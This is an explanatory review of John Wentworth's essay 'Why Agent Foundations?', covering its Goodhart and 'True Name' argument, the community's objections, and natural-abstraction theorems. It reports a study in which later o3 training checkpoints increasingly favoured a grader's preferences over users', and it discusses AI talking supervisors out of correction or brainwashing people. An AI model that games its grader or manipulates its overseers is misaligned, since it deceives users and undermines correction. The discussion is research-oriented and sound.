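# John Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" and its reception

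## What the 2022 post argued

On 25 March 2022 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published a short essay, *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation*, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site whose members have long been interested in the risks of AI, and the Alignment Forum is its companion site for technical research. The essay concerns AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. Some people in the field believe that nobody can reliably align a very capable system until notions such as goal, optimization and abstraction have exact mathematical definitions. The search for those definitions is called agent foundations, where an agent is anything that tries to bring about what it wants. Typical questions, according to the Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page, include how a mind can reason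 about a world too large for it to consider whole, and how it can reason when it does not know everything its beliefs imply. Other researchers prefer what the same page calls more prosaic approaches.

Wentworth wrote the post for newcomers to alignment. He observed that they soon meet a group who claim the field will make no substantive progress without answers to "weird pseudophilosophical questions", and that they cannot find out why otherwise sensible people think so. The reasons were scattered across many posts, and the one post that addressed the question directly did so entirely in metaphor.

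Wentworth thought the essay "mostly fails". It gives the abstract reasons for the research, but to convey the intuitions it would have had to follow the paths by which researchers arrive at these questions. He published it because a better version was a long way off. He also said he was not trying to persuade people who already held strong opposing opinions, which is relevant to their objections.

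Wentworth started out in biology and finance, as he told Filan (2022) two months later in the podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming for as long as the concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information, keeping a model of the surroundings and making decisions. But the models they write down are equations for a changing chemical system, and biologists have no procedure for getting from those equations to the cell's goals and world model. Wentworth sees the same difficulty in neural networks, which people readily describe as wanting things but which contain far too many numbers for a person to read. He specializes in abstraction, roughly the question of which summaries of the world a mind can work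 with. In *The Plan*, a description of his research strategy, he gives his engineering goal as a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would measure abstractions and display them in a standard legible form.

### The argument in five premises

Wentworth set out his case in running prose. As a list of premises it comes to this:

1. An AI that people train on their own labels of good and bad acquires either a flawed target (whatever looks good to the labelers) or a target that departs from the labels in new settings.
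2. Flawed targets fail when a system optimizes hard for them.
3. Some mathematical formulations of a concept do not fail in this way.
4. Alignment needs such formulations, for human values or for something that points to them, and for optimizers and goals. These lead down to world models, abstraction and other components of agency.
5. Researchers are unlikely to hit on a working alignment technique by luck.

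If all five hold, the foundational questions are a necessary part of the engineering.

The first premise comes from what Wentworth called "the obvious stupid idea" for alignment. In this approach, people label plans, actions and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to seek the good ones and avoid the bad ones. He kept the description general on purpose, but gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's behavior steer its training. He then supposed that developers could do this efficiently and at scale, and asked what would still go wrong.

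The first problem is that people sometimes mistakenly label a bad thing "good". Training then selects for a system that does the same, so the system learns to pursue what looks good to people. The second problem would remain even if every label were right. Training favors strategies that earn good labels in the training environment, but elsewhere those strategies may produce results that people would not label good. Wentworth compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced a species that uses condoms. With either problem, the results look fine at first glance, and Wentworth conceded that neither is obviously very bad alone, since the system behaves roughly well in situations close to its training.

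A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about, and Goodhart's law states that a proxy stops being a good one when it becomes the target of optimization. Wentworth argued that proxies become bad because of optimization pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for whatever scores highest on its target. He illustrated this with a story about a Soviet nail factory, where the number and weight of nails were both reasonable signs of a useful factory until planners began rewarding them. The planners first rewarded the number of nails, and within a few years the factory was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made nails like lumps of steel.

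In daily life, things that look good to a person mostly are good, but optimizing for appearance weakens that link. A milkshake made to look good in a photograph is already a little worse to drink. In Wentworth's extreme case, a powerful AI optimizes the whole world for appearance and produces a "Potemkin village world" that looks splendid but has nothing behind it. It might not even contain living people, since even happy people sometimes look unhappy to a labeler. The nail factory is an anecdote and the Potemkin world is a thought experiment, so the evidence is illustrative. The argument also depends on future systems applying a great deal of optimization pressure, which Wentworth assumed they will.

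### Correlation, mutual information and the radio leak

Wentworth rejects the conclusion, which many people draw from Goodhart's law, that every target is an imperfect proxy and that hard optimization must always end badly. His counterexample comes from security engineering. Designers of some electronic equipment, worried that it leaks secrets by radio, arrange for the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the signals inside the device. A clever adversary later uses fourth-order statistics to recover information about the internal signals anyway. If the designers had instead arranged for zero *mutual information* between the leak and the internal signals, no adversary could have learned anything from the leak, however hard they tried.

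The example depends on a difference between two measures. Correlation picks up only the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together along a straight line. Mutual information picks up dependence of any kind, and its definition starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, each with probability p(x). Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen another variable Y:

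H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y)

Mutual information is the difference, the number of bits that Y reveals about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio leaks its square, Y = X². X averages 0, and so does XY, because XY = X³ = X for these values. The correlation between X and Y is therefore exactly zero. But an adversary who picks up Y = 0 knows X with certainty, and one who picks up Y = 1 knows it is −1 or 1. The entropy of X is H(X) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Y is 0 one third of the time, leaving no uncertainty about X, and 1 two thirds of the time, leaving one bit, so H(X|Y) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67 bits. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, more than half of the information in X. An adversary could find the dependence by comparing X² and Y², which are always equal. The average of X²Y² is a fourth-order statistic, the kind in Wentworth's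 story.

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, which means that p(x|y) = p(x) for every value the adversary might hear. Whatever comes over the radio, the odds on the internal signal stay where they were. Anything the adversary computes from Y is also independent of X, so a search through all possible decoding methods would find none that works. This is the sense in which optimization pressure stops mattering. (Commenters soon asked whether a real device could reach exact zero, and whether the adversary might know other things besides the leak.)

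Wentworth uses the term "True Name" for a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended under strong optimization. He first wrote that the formulation must be sufficiently "precise", but changed the word to "robust" after a commenter objected that precision is in one sense the opposite of generality. The same commenter thought that robustness to optimization follows from having a True Name but does not define one. Wentworth largely agreed that it is not the definition, though he thought it might be a sufficient condition.

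A single good example refutes the claim that no formulation ever escapes Goodhart's law, but it gives much weaker support to the hope that human values have such a formulation. Wentworth seems to have recognized this, since he wrote of the True Name of human values "insofar as such a thing exists" and described finding True Names as a rare skill that most people have never encountered firsthand.

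### What alignment would need

Wentworth's proposed remedies correspond to the two problems with labels. Where the labels themselves are a poor proxy, a True Name for human values might solve the problem. So might a *pointer* to human values, from which the right formulation could be generated automatically. He again uses nails as an analogy, since nobody has written down what makes a nail valuable, but an efficient market still produces good nails. A substitute target might also work, such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction from the people in charge of it.

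If a system is trained on good labels but learns a different target, the useful True Names would be those of optimizers and goals. Researchers could use them to inspect a trained system directly and see whether it contained an internal optimizer with a goal very different from the intended one. Ideally, the same techniques would work on physical systems such as humans, which would provide a way to point at human values.

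Wentworth then wrote that, whatever strategy one starts from, "we typically find" that robustness requires robust formulations of some intuitive concepts, and that people who look for them soon end up looking for the True Names of optimization, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness (the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about). He was generalizing from experience. The essay works through only one strategy, a deliberately bad one, so readers have to take his word about the others.

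Several readers could not see how a question about values turned into a question about world models, and one asked in the comments for the missing step. Wentworth answered with an imaginary dialogue. A philosopher begins a problem about Alice and Bob, who both want an apple. An alignment researcher, who is trying to write the problem as a computer program, interrupts to ask what "wanting" is. They settle provisionally on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. The researcher then asks what the function's inputs are, and the standard answer is variables in the agent's model of the world. But something must make the variable "apple" in Alice's head correspond to an actual apple, or else Alice wants only a certain pattern in her own sense data. Stating even a very simple ethical problem precisely therefore raises questions about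 world models and about what counts as a thing in the world. Wentworth's work on abstraction addresses the second question.

### Whether luck might be enough

Wentworth himself raised the obvious objection that people solve problems without exact definitions all the time. Markets and reputation systems produced good nails long before economists had robust mathematical accounts of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message with a random key used only once, was intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it.

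Wentworth accepted that alignment could go the same way. But he worried that researchers might just as easily fail by accident, and that without the True Name they would have "no idea until it's too late", because the failures he had described look like successes at first. People repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often disastrously, because it is seldom obvious which parts of a working system make it work.

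These points support the claim that a team without the right definitions may be unable to tell a lucky success from a failure, but they do not show how probable a lucky success is. Wentworth asserted that the world provides "lots of evidence" against it, mostly from existing problems that resemble alignment and that nobody has solved by default. He named none of these problems and left the matter as "a story for another post". The omission is serious because the claim that foundational work is *necessary* depends on lucky success being improbable. A reader who thinks that ordinary methods have a good chance could accept the rest of the essay and conclude only that True Names would be a valuable safeguard.

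### How to recognize a True Name

A definition can look right and still fail, as zero correlation did, so researchers need a way to check one before they rely on it. Wentworth treats Goodhart's law as a failure of generalization. Optimization pushes the world into unfamiliar conditions, where the proxy no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. A True Name is a formulation that generalizes as intended. It should turn up in many places, so one way to find it is to examine many different instances of a concept and try to extract the same formulation from each.

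The stricter "real acid test" requires showing, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people intuitively expect of the concept. Zero mutual information passes the mathematical half of the test because it provably rules out every method of decoding the leak. Wentworth noted in the comments that proof usually matters most for mathematical concepts such as probability and information, while experiments usually matter most for physical ones.

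His physical example, also from the comments, explains why searching for one True Name involves searching for others. Someone in 1665 wants the True Name of force, the strength of a push or a pull. They can measure force by how far a spring stretches, but they don't yet know whether that measurement will mean the same thing in new situations. Everyday experience suggests that heavier objects take more force to move and that a stronger push speeds things up faster, so force should have some robust relation to mass and acceleration. By Wentworth's account, mass already had a satisfactory definition at the time, but acceleration did not. Once all three are defined, experiments confirm that force equals mass times acceleration over an enormous range of cases, and that relation is a main reason to trust the definition of force. Such relations also help researchers find definitions in the first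 place. Heat, for example, is much easier to define once temperature has been defined. Wentworth used the same example with Filan to explain why he treats intelligence, agency, optimization and world models as a cluster that researchers must work out more or less together.

In the interview, Wentworth also described a proposed definition that did badly on the test. Certain theorems imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system by trading with it, the system must be maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Financial markets are very hard to extract free money from, so Wentworth looked for the market's utility function, and found an existing result that even an ideal market need not have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one stock for the other depends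 on the trades they made along the way, because different sequences of trades leave different traders rich. The theorems rely on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on history. Wentworth concluded that the mathematics of ideal agents needed revision. He also mentioned a subtler sign of a wrong concept, which is that theorems built on it tend to need very restrictive assumptions and have weak conclusions.

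### First reception

LessWrong's editors curated the post, which recommends it to all the site's readers. The editor who curated it liked having a full story of why this research bears on alignment, and called the piece "simply written and mercifully short". Another reader said it should be the standard introduction to the subject and wanted it in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Someone else said it got them to take up agent foundations.

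Other writers on LessWrong linked to the essay often. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, from December 2023, lists 42 links to it from other posts and comments, and ranks it 15th among the posts of 2022 when links are weighted by the votes that the linking pages received. LessWrong also holds a yearly review in which members vote on the worth of older posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, from February 2024, 5,330 posts were published in 2022 and 168 of them were on the ballot. The essay finished 42nd, with 333 people voting, which put it among the 50 posts that the site highlights for each year. All of these are the judgments of one community, in which agent foundations already had a following, and they are better evidence that people found the explanation useful than that the argument is sound.

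In February 2026, *Why Agent Foundations?* was still first on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, ahead of older and better-known introductions. The posts linking to the essay in June 2026 included one called "Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations".

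## Objections to the argument and the replies

Most of the early criticism came in the comments on the essay, where Wentworth answered much of it. Commenters focused on the third and fourth premises, that some formulations survive strong optimization and that alignment requires them. They said less about the first two, for which there is now some experimental evidence.

### Flawed targets

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a language model learns to seek the approval of its grader, the process that scores its answers during training. This is hard to measure because a good grader usually rewards what people want, so a model trying to please the grader behaves like one trying to please its users. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader does not show which it is trying to please. The full paper, *Measuring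 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of a model that comes to believe its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in code. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

The researchers therefore taught the model that the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another, by training it further on synthetic documents that present both claims as fact. They then measured how often it did what each party preferred. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions did what the grader preferred more often than earlier ones.

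This supports the first premise, since further training moved the model toward whoever assigns the score. It is weaker evidence about the second, which concerns what happens when a much stronger system optimizes hard for a flawed target. It also doesn't show that mathematical definitions are the remedy. Better graders or safety training might reduce the tendency, and Højmark and colleagues detected it with a behavioral test that needs no formal account of a goal. Wentworth wanted the True Names of goals and optimizers for a similar purpose. A behavioral test, however, can reveal only conflicts that its designers think to set up.

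Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, challenged the need for a robust target. Turner's post of 29 November 2022, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, links to *Why Agent Foundations?* and states its thesis in its title. The thesis can be illustrated by comparing two designs. An AI that searches for whatever plan a grader would score highest is in effect looking for plans that fool the grader. An AI might instead have values that influence its decisions directly, as a parent's love for a child does. A clever enough scheme could fool the parent's rough sense of what is good for the child, but the parent doesn't want to find that scheme.

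If developers could build the second kind of system, a flawed value would not automatically lead to disaster, and the second premise would have to be limited to systems that optimize against their own evaluations. Developers would still have to instill roughly the right values, and the o3 result suggests that at least one kind of training pushes systems toward satisfying the grader instead.

A reader of the 2022 essay also mentioned Stuart Armstrong's description of a utility function, and a way of optimizing it, for which Goodhart's law does little harm. Another commenter replied that Armstrong's construction requires knowing both the proxy and its difference from the true values. Anyone who knows both can add them to get the true values, so the hard part of the problem is already solved.

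### Whether zero is achievable

The commenter TLW objected to the radio example, arguing that nobody can build a device whose leak has exactly zero mutual information with its internal signals, or confirm that they have built one. Gravity alone makes any two objects affect each other slightly, and the chance that other influences exactly cancel the effect is zero.

A finite sample cannot confirm whether two variables are independent. In TLW's example, someone flips two fair coins three times each, and both come up heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, but their results match on every flip, and the mutual information calculated from the observed frequencies is about 0.92 bits. TLW compared answering Goodhart's law with zero mutual information to answering the halting problem, which no program can solve in general, by assuming a machine that solves it.

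Wentworth welcomed the objection because it let him make a technical point he had left out of the post, that Goodhart failures are about generalization and not about approximation. Let u be the true utility and u′ a proxy that is always within ε of it, so that |u′ − u| < ε for every option. Let *a* be the option with the highest true utility and *b* the option with the highest proxy score. Then:

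u(b) > u′(b) − ε ≥ u′(a) − ε > u(a) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is close to true utility, and the middle step holds because *b* beats *a* on the proxy. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses less than 2ε of true utility. If utility runs from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never off by as much as 1, the loss is under 2 points however many options the system searches. Real Goodhart failures, such as the nail factory's, require a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere.

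TLW called this interesting but could not see how it met the objection. The bound assumes that the proxy is close everywhere, and TLW had objected that nobody can establish this from data. Two finite samples give neither the exact mutual information nor a guaranteed approximation of it. TLW added that many quantities cannot be computed even approximately, and that the value function of a powerful AI tends to be one of them.

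Wentworth replied that engineers do not need a general method, just as programmers write software that avoids infinite loops although no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. TLW thought the comparison failed because a programmer can read the code, whereas people know a physical system only through a finite number of observations. Another defender of the essay responded that engineers know a lot about how their hardware works, and that a thick enough lead wall reduces a signal to within an acceptable tolerance of zero.

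Wentworth's theorem is correct, and it refutes the idea that even a tiny imperfection must ruin a proxy. Mutual information also tolerates small errors, because no processing of a signal can extract more information about a secret than the signal carries. If each message reveals at most a thousandth of a bit about a fixed 128-bit key, with fresh noise each time, an adversary needs at least 128,000 messages to learn the whole key. But TLW was right that the closeness of a proxy needs a basis. For a metal box, that basis is well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of human values from which to derive an ε.

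### Two harmless signals that reveal a secret

Another commenter called Wentworth's claim about the radio "flat out wrong" because an adversary who observes both a device's electricity use and its radio leak could work out its private key, even if any two of the three are independent of each other.

Three bits are enough to show how. Let A be the radio signal, B the electricity use and C the secret. A and B are independent fair coin flips, and C = A xor B, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. The four possible cases are equally likely:

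| A (radio) | B (electricity) | C (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An adversary who hears A = 0 is left with the first two rows, in which C is 0 once and 1 once. The same happens with A = 1, so I(A;C) = 0, and by symmetry I(B;C) = 0. With both signals, however, only one row remains, and the secret is certain:

I(A,B ; C) = H(C) − H(C|A,B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

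In the one-time pad, which Wentworth had used as an example of security, neither the encrypted message nor the random key alone reveals anything about the original message, but together they reveal all of it.

The fix is to require zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary observes, taken jointly. Mutual information is still a usable concept, but the designer now needs a complete list of what the adversary can observe, which can't be derived from any theorem about mutual information.

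Another commenter, who thought Wentworth's replies to TLW insufficient, made the same distinction more generally. Designers can overlook a channel, such as the vibrations of the electronics or a magnetic link between two parts, or they can know about a channel but fail to foresee every way of exploiting it. A True Name deals with the second failure in principle, but offers only guidance about where to look for overlooked channels. The commenter concluded that if True Names were supposed to produce designs that withstand unlimited optimization, the strategy was "kind of sunk", but that they were still necessary for any safety argument simple enough to hold up.

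Wentworth agreed that this was "basically right". He added that a proof from stated assumptions rules out large classes of unforeseen problems at once, and that finding an assumption to be false reveals a problem nobody knew about. This claim is more modest than the essay's and easier to defend.

### From one example to alignment

TLW also objected that the radio story is about keeping information from an enemy, which resembles containing a hostile AI. But the defender who brought up the lead wall had described the aim as building systems that are on people's side and use their own abilities to keep the plan on course. Small flaws would then matter less, because nothing would be looking for them. The defender accepted the point about the example and conceded that Wentworth "did not actually provide an argument" that alignment might be achievable by "guessing true names", but still thought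 the approach made sense for different reasons.

Others asked for more examples, and one asked why useful True Names should exist in general. Wentworth listed force, pressure, temperature, charge and "basically anything with standard units and measurement instruments", and in mathematics, probability, continuity, causality and equilibrium. All of these were once vague intuitions. The list shows that the radio example is not an isolated case, but it includes only successes, so it cannot show how often such searches fail.

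### Whether human values are too messy

One reader thought the imaginary researcher in Wentworth's dialogue about Alice, Bob and the apple was being pedantic, since a programmer could represent the apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a utility function that returns 1 when the owner is Alice. This avoids the problem inside a program, where the apple is only a variable. A system acting in the real world still needs a way to connect that variable to the physical apple.

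The more serious dispute was over whether values have a clean formulation. Charlie Steiner doubted that values or pointers to values have one. He regarded some of his own intuitions as real values and others as mere biases, and drew the line between them "in a thoroughly messy way".

Wentworth asked for evidence of inherent messiness, since anything without a known True Name will look messy, either because it is or because the observer has not yet found the right description. As an undergraduate he had argued to his advisor that some of their goals in systems biology were unrealistic because biology was inherently messy, and he later decided he had been completely wrong. He suggested that it would be evidence of real messiness if many capable people failed to find a clean formulation despite strong incentives. Few people have the skill, so that evidence is usually weak. One reader worried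 that this made the claim hard to falsify, since any apparent mess could be blamed on a poor description.

Wentworth also suggested, more tentatively, that a messy world might be impossible. A butterfly's wingbeat can change the course of a hurricane, but if billions of butterflies matter equally, knowing about a million of them tells a forecaster almost nothing, and together they are well described as random noise. Whatever is not simple structure would then be noise, which is also simple to describe. Steiner replied that a messy room, unlike a random arrangement of atoms, has structure, but people find it hard to use. Wentworth accepted this and said the disagreement was about whether people could use such structure once they had figured it out, or whether the human brain is incapable of using it. Another commenter suspected that the butterfly argument fails where agents are involved, because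 optimization can make many small effects add up instead of canceling.

Steiner also objected to Wentworth's example of a clean pointer to a messy value, a competitive nail market with reputations. Steiner argued that this pointer works only in a small region around the present world, and fails if the factory owner becomes too smart or the economy too irrational. Wentworth replied that economists have a formal theory of markets, so they know the conditions under which the pointer breaks, and that one of these is a factory owner clever enough to get around the market. The point about the smart factory owner seems to me to be Steiner's best, because a very capable AI would be that kind of participant. The example shows that people can use a formal theory to predict when a pointer will fail, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the pointer will hold.

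Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thought it was easy to point at "Steve's preferences right now" but hard to say what an AI should do with them. About 38 years of experience had made those preferences inconsistent, easy to manipulate and unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so an AI should not simply maximize them. Byrnes may not know what it should do instead, and an AI that aims for whatever he will endorse in hindsight has a reason to brainwash him. Any answer to what the AI ought to do is a value judgment that rests on the same untidy preferences. Byrnes held this view with low confidence, but a clean theory of how preferences arise would not answer his objection.

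A related comment concerned the values of groups, which Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and others proved do not exist under the obvious definitions. The commenter still expected to find something positive and exact to say about them, but suspected that people who look for the True Name of one concept usually find the True Name of a different one.

### Manipulation and corrigibility

In the 2022 essay, Wentworth suggested corrigibility as a possible substitute for the True Name of human values. Byrnes returned to this idea in May 2026, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. A corrigible AI must not talk its supervisors out of correcting it, so a definition of corrigibility must distinguish manipulating people from giving them good advice, though both can change what a person wants.

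Byrnes argued that people rely on a mistaken picture of free will to draw the distinction. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. This treats a person's will as having no cause of its own. But everyone's desires have causes, and the better an AI can predict how a person will respond to each remark, the less sense the distinction makes.

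Byrnes then looked for a replacement and found problems with each candidate:

- An AI could avoid changing what people would have wanted had it done nothing. But true information can change what people want. (Max Harms, who had proposed this as a stopgap, replied that it concerns only ultimate values, so the AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed.)
- Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" identifies an agent by results that are easier to predict than the actions leading to them. A person brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then makes a clever plan to get them, still qualifies.
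- An AI could supply information without caring what people conclude from it. But a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, and Byrnes wants AI to explain difficult truths about alignment.

He guessed that none of these concepts has a True Name, or at least none that would help with alignment.

Some commenters thought Byrnes had given up too much. One noted that control theory can describe a system as "controlling for" something when it pushes an error signal toward zero, without any mysterious will. Another defined deception as causing false beliefs that lead someone to serve the deceiver's preferences. Byrnes accepted that an incoherent everyday concept can be close to a well-defined one. But those definitions handle false beliefs better than changed desires, which were his main concern.

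Wentworth argued indirectly that corrigibility does have a True Name. He supposed that general intelligence works by splitting problems into subproblems and handing each to another copy of a general problem-solver. A copy could often do better on its own subproblem by taking over the others, but a mind whose parts did this constantly could not carry out complicated plans. A powerful general intelligence must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another, and perhaps most such minds arrive at the same one. Wentworth called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it does not identify the solution.

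Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He argued that someone drying a sweater for an evening out keeps the goal of looking nice in the back of their mind, and so rejects a dryer setting that would shrink the sweater. Wentworth replied that people lose sight of their larger goals all the time. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice the failure and learn from it. A third commenter thought the puzzle remained even for a mind that does one thing at a time. A person trying to buy food might set a reminder, but would never consider inducing vomiting to get hungrier and buy more.

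Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his conclusion does not fully address the problem Byrnes raised. A part of a mind is given a subgoal that is already defined, so there is a fact about whether another part has overwritten it. People, however, are still working out what they want, and Byrnes's problem was how to help them do so without deciding for them.

### Difficulty as a matter of degree

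The fifth premise holds that researchers are unlikely to succeed by luck. One commenter, who otherwise liked the essay, rejected the choice between alignment by default and True Names. The commenter argued that it is unknown how strongly training pushes a system to resist correction, and at what level of capability the push begins. If there is no push, alignment happens by default. The stronger the push, the better the ordinary methods for keeping systems correctable and detecting bad behavior need to be. Foundational insights would be indispensable only in the extreme case. Another commenter described the unknown as how strong supervision must be before a trained model does what its supervisors intended.

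Another reader asked why alignment should be special. Researchers routinely describe simple decision-making programs as "agents" that receive "rewards", and improve them without finding the True Name of either word. The essay's partial answer is that alignment failures look like successes at first, but the extent to which they do varies. Tests like the one on o3 reveal some failures early, and the o3 result also suggests that the unknown quantity is above zero for at least one kind of training. Without the evidence that Wentworth postponed, readers have little reason to place the difficulty at the extreme.

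### Theory without experiments

Agent foundations is worth pursuing only if its researchers have some way to find out when they are wrong. In August 2025 Alex Altair, who works in the field, published *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* on LessWrong. In the classical picture, scientists look for a simple theory that fits their observations and then test its predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair thought agent foundations fit neither description, and he found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant.

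The highest-voted comment on LessWrong, posted anonymously, argued that a researcher who cannot imagine a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is the wrong one for the question. The theorems may be certain and still have nothing to do with real agents. The commenter also rejected the common argument that pure mathematics often turns out to be useful. People seldom hear about the mathematics that never found an application, so the famous successes are weak evidence of a new theory's odds. The same criticism applies to Wentworth's list of True Names, and many of the physical concepts on that list came with measuring instruments.

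Another critic compared the field to string theory, with idealized superintelligence in place of extreme energies. Altair called this a misconception and said the field aimed to understand agency in general and to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic replied that the comparison concerned the method, not the aim. Altair accepts that experimental results must eventually matter, so the remaining disagreement is about how long theorists can sensibly work without experiments.

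The 12 June 2026 post *"AF needs empirical grounding" is a meaningless valley of compromise*, which links to Wentworth's essay, rejects in its title the compromise that agent foundations (AF) needs empirical grounding. Wentworth's standard in 2022 was close to that compromise, since his acid test for a True Name called for experiments as well as proofs.

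## The mathematics of natural abstraction and its reviewers

Wentworth chose to formalize abstraction first because his dialogue about Alice and the apple ended with the question of what counts as a thing in the world. In one setting from physics, a gas in a sealed box, the answer seems to be the same for every observer.

Suppose someone numbers the molecules and asks for the velocity of molecule 57 an hour from now. Every collision magnifies any error in the starting positions, so each extra digit of precision buys only a little more time before the forecast becomes worthless. Collisions move energy around without changing the total, however, so the total energy is still informative after everything else has washed out. The best forecast available is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution:

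p(v) ∝ exp(−mv² / 2kT)

Here m is the molecule's mass, v its velocity, k a constant of nature and T the temperature, which depends only on the average energy per molecule. Anyone who cannot simulate the entire box exactly has to use energy or something equivalent to it, and even a cleverer observer would find no further quantity that improves the forecast.

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to the everyday world. It holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same concepts, because only a little of the information in any part of the world is useful elsewhere. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair, because noise erases the effects of single hairs before they reach the mouse. Other animals near the cat have reason to track the same facts. If the hypothesis is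 true, people should be able to recognize many of the concepts inside an AI, and might find something close to human values among them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is separate from any mathematical account of it. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's research in March 2023, found that readers often confused the two. They used "universality hypothesis" for the claim about minds, and "redundant information hypothesis" for Wentworth's proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information the world stores in many places. For example, any small patch of a turning gear reveals how fast the gear is rotating, but no distant patch reveals the velocity of a particular atom. Minds could converge on shared concepts even if redundancy were the wrong description of those concepts.

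Redundancy alone also admits too many concepts. A gear's speed and temperature can each be read from many patches of the gear, so any mixture of the two is redundant, but nobody thinks in terms of such mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore listed a further claim, that the concepts minds actually use form a roughly discrete set.

### Two early theorems

Wentworth, who discussed the idea with Filan as "information at a distance", first tried to make it exact with the Telephone Theorem. The name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the original message and X₁, X₂ and so on the successive versions, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information I(X₀;Xₜ) can never rise along the line and can never go below zero, so it must level off. The loss between any two players far enough along therefore shrinks toward nothing:

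I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ) → 0

The right-hand side is the information about the original message that the earlier version gives someone who already has the later one. When it is near zero, both players would make nearly the same forecast of the original message. The theorem is that this forecast, P(X₀|Xₜ), written fₜ(Xₜ), settles to a fixed value as t grows, which makes it a conserved quantity, like energy in the gas.

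Suppose the message is two random bits, and that players always pass on the first correctly but flip the second one time in ten. Of the original 2 bits of information, about 1.53 survive one whisper and about 1.01 survive ten, and the total approaches 1 as the whispers continue. Eventually only the first bit survives, which every player has in common.

The second result concerns the details that an abstraction leaves out. A summary as simple as temperature might still leave a hopelessly complicated distribution over the molecules. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics, limits how complicated it can be. Suppose many observations X depend on unknown parameters Θ, and that a short summary G(X), with far fewer numbers than there are observations, preserves everything the data reveal about Θ, so that P(Θ|X) = P(Θ|G(X)). The original theorem covers independent observations.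 Wentworth generalized it to observations that influence one another through a sparse network, and in outline his version gives:

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ)) · h(X) · (a few exceptional factors)

Each Xᵢ is a small group of neighboring variables, U depends only on the parameters, g and h depend only on the data, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call distributions of this form the exponential family and find them easy to work with. The gas is an example, where U = −1/kT and each gᵢ is the energy of one molecule.

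Wentworth hoped to show that natural abstractions always leave the details in this convenient form. In 2022 he thought he had a proof, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement itself was false.

### The reviews of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the first full proofs of both theorems about a year and a half after Wentworth published sketches. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with a long history in agent foundations, published a more personal review soon afterward. He had hoped for years to find such a theory, and had questioned Wentworth about the mathematics through a 36-hour journey of delayed flights.

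Both reviews objected that the theorems concern infinite limits. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy, so it isn't an abstraction at an infinite distance. Nearly every concept people care about applies at intermediate distances.

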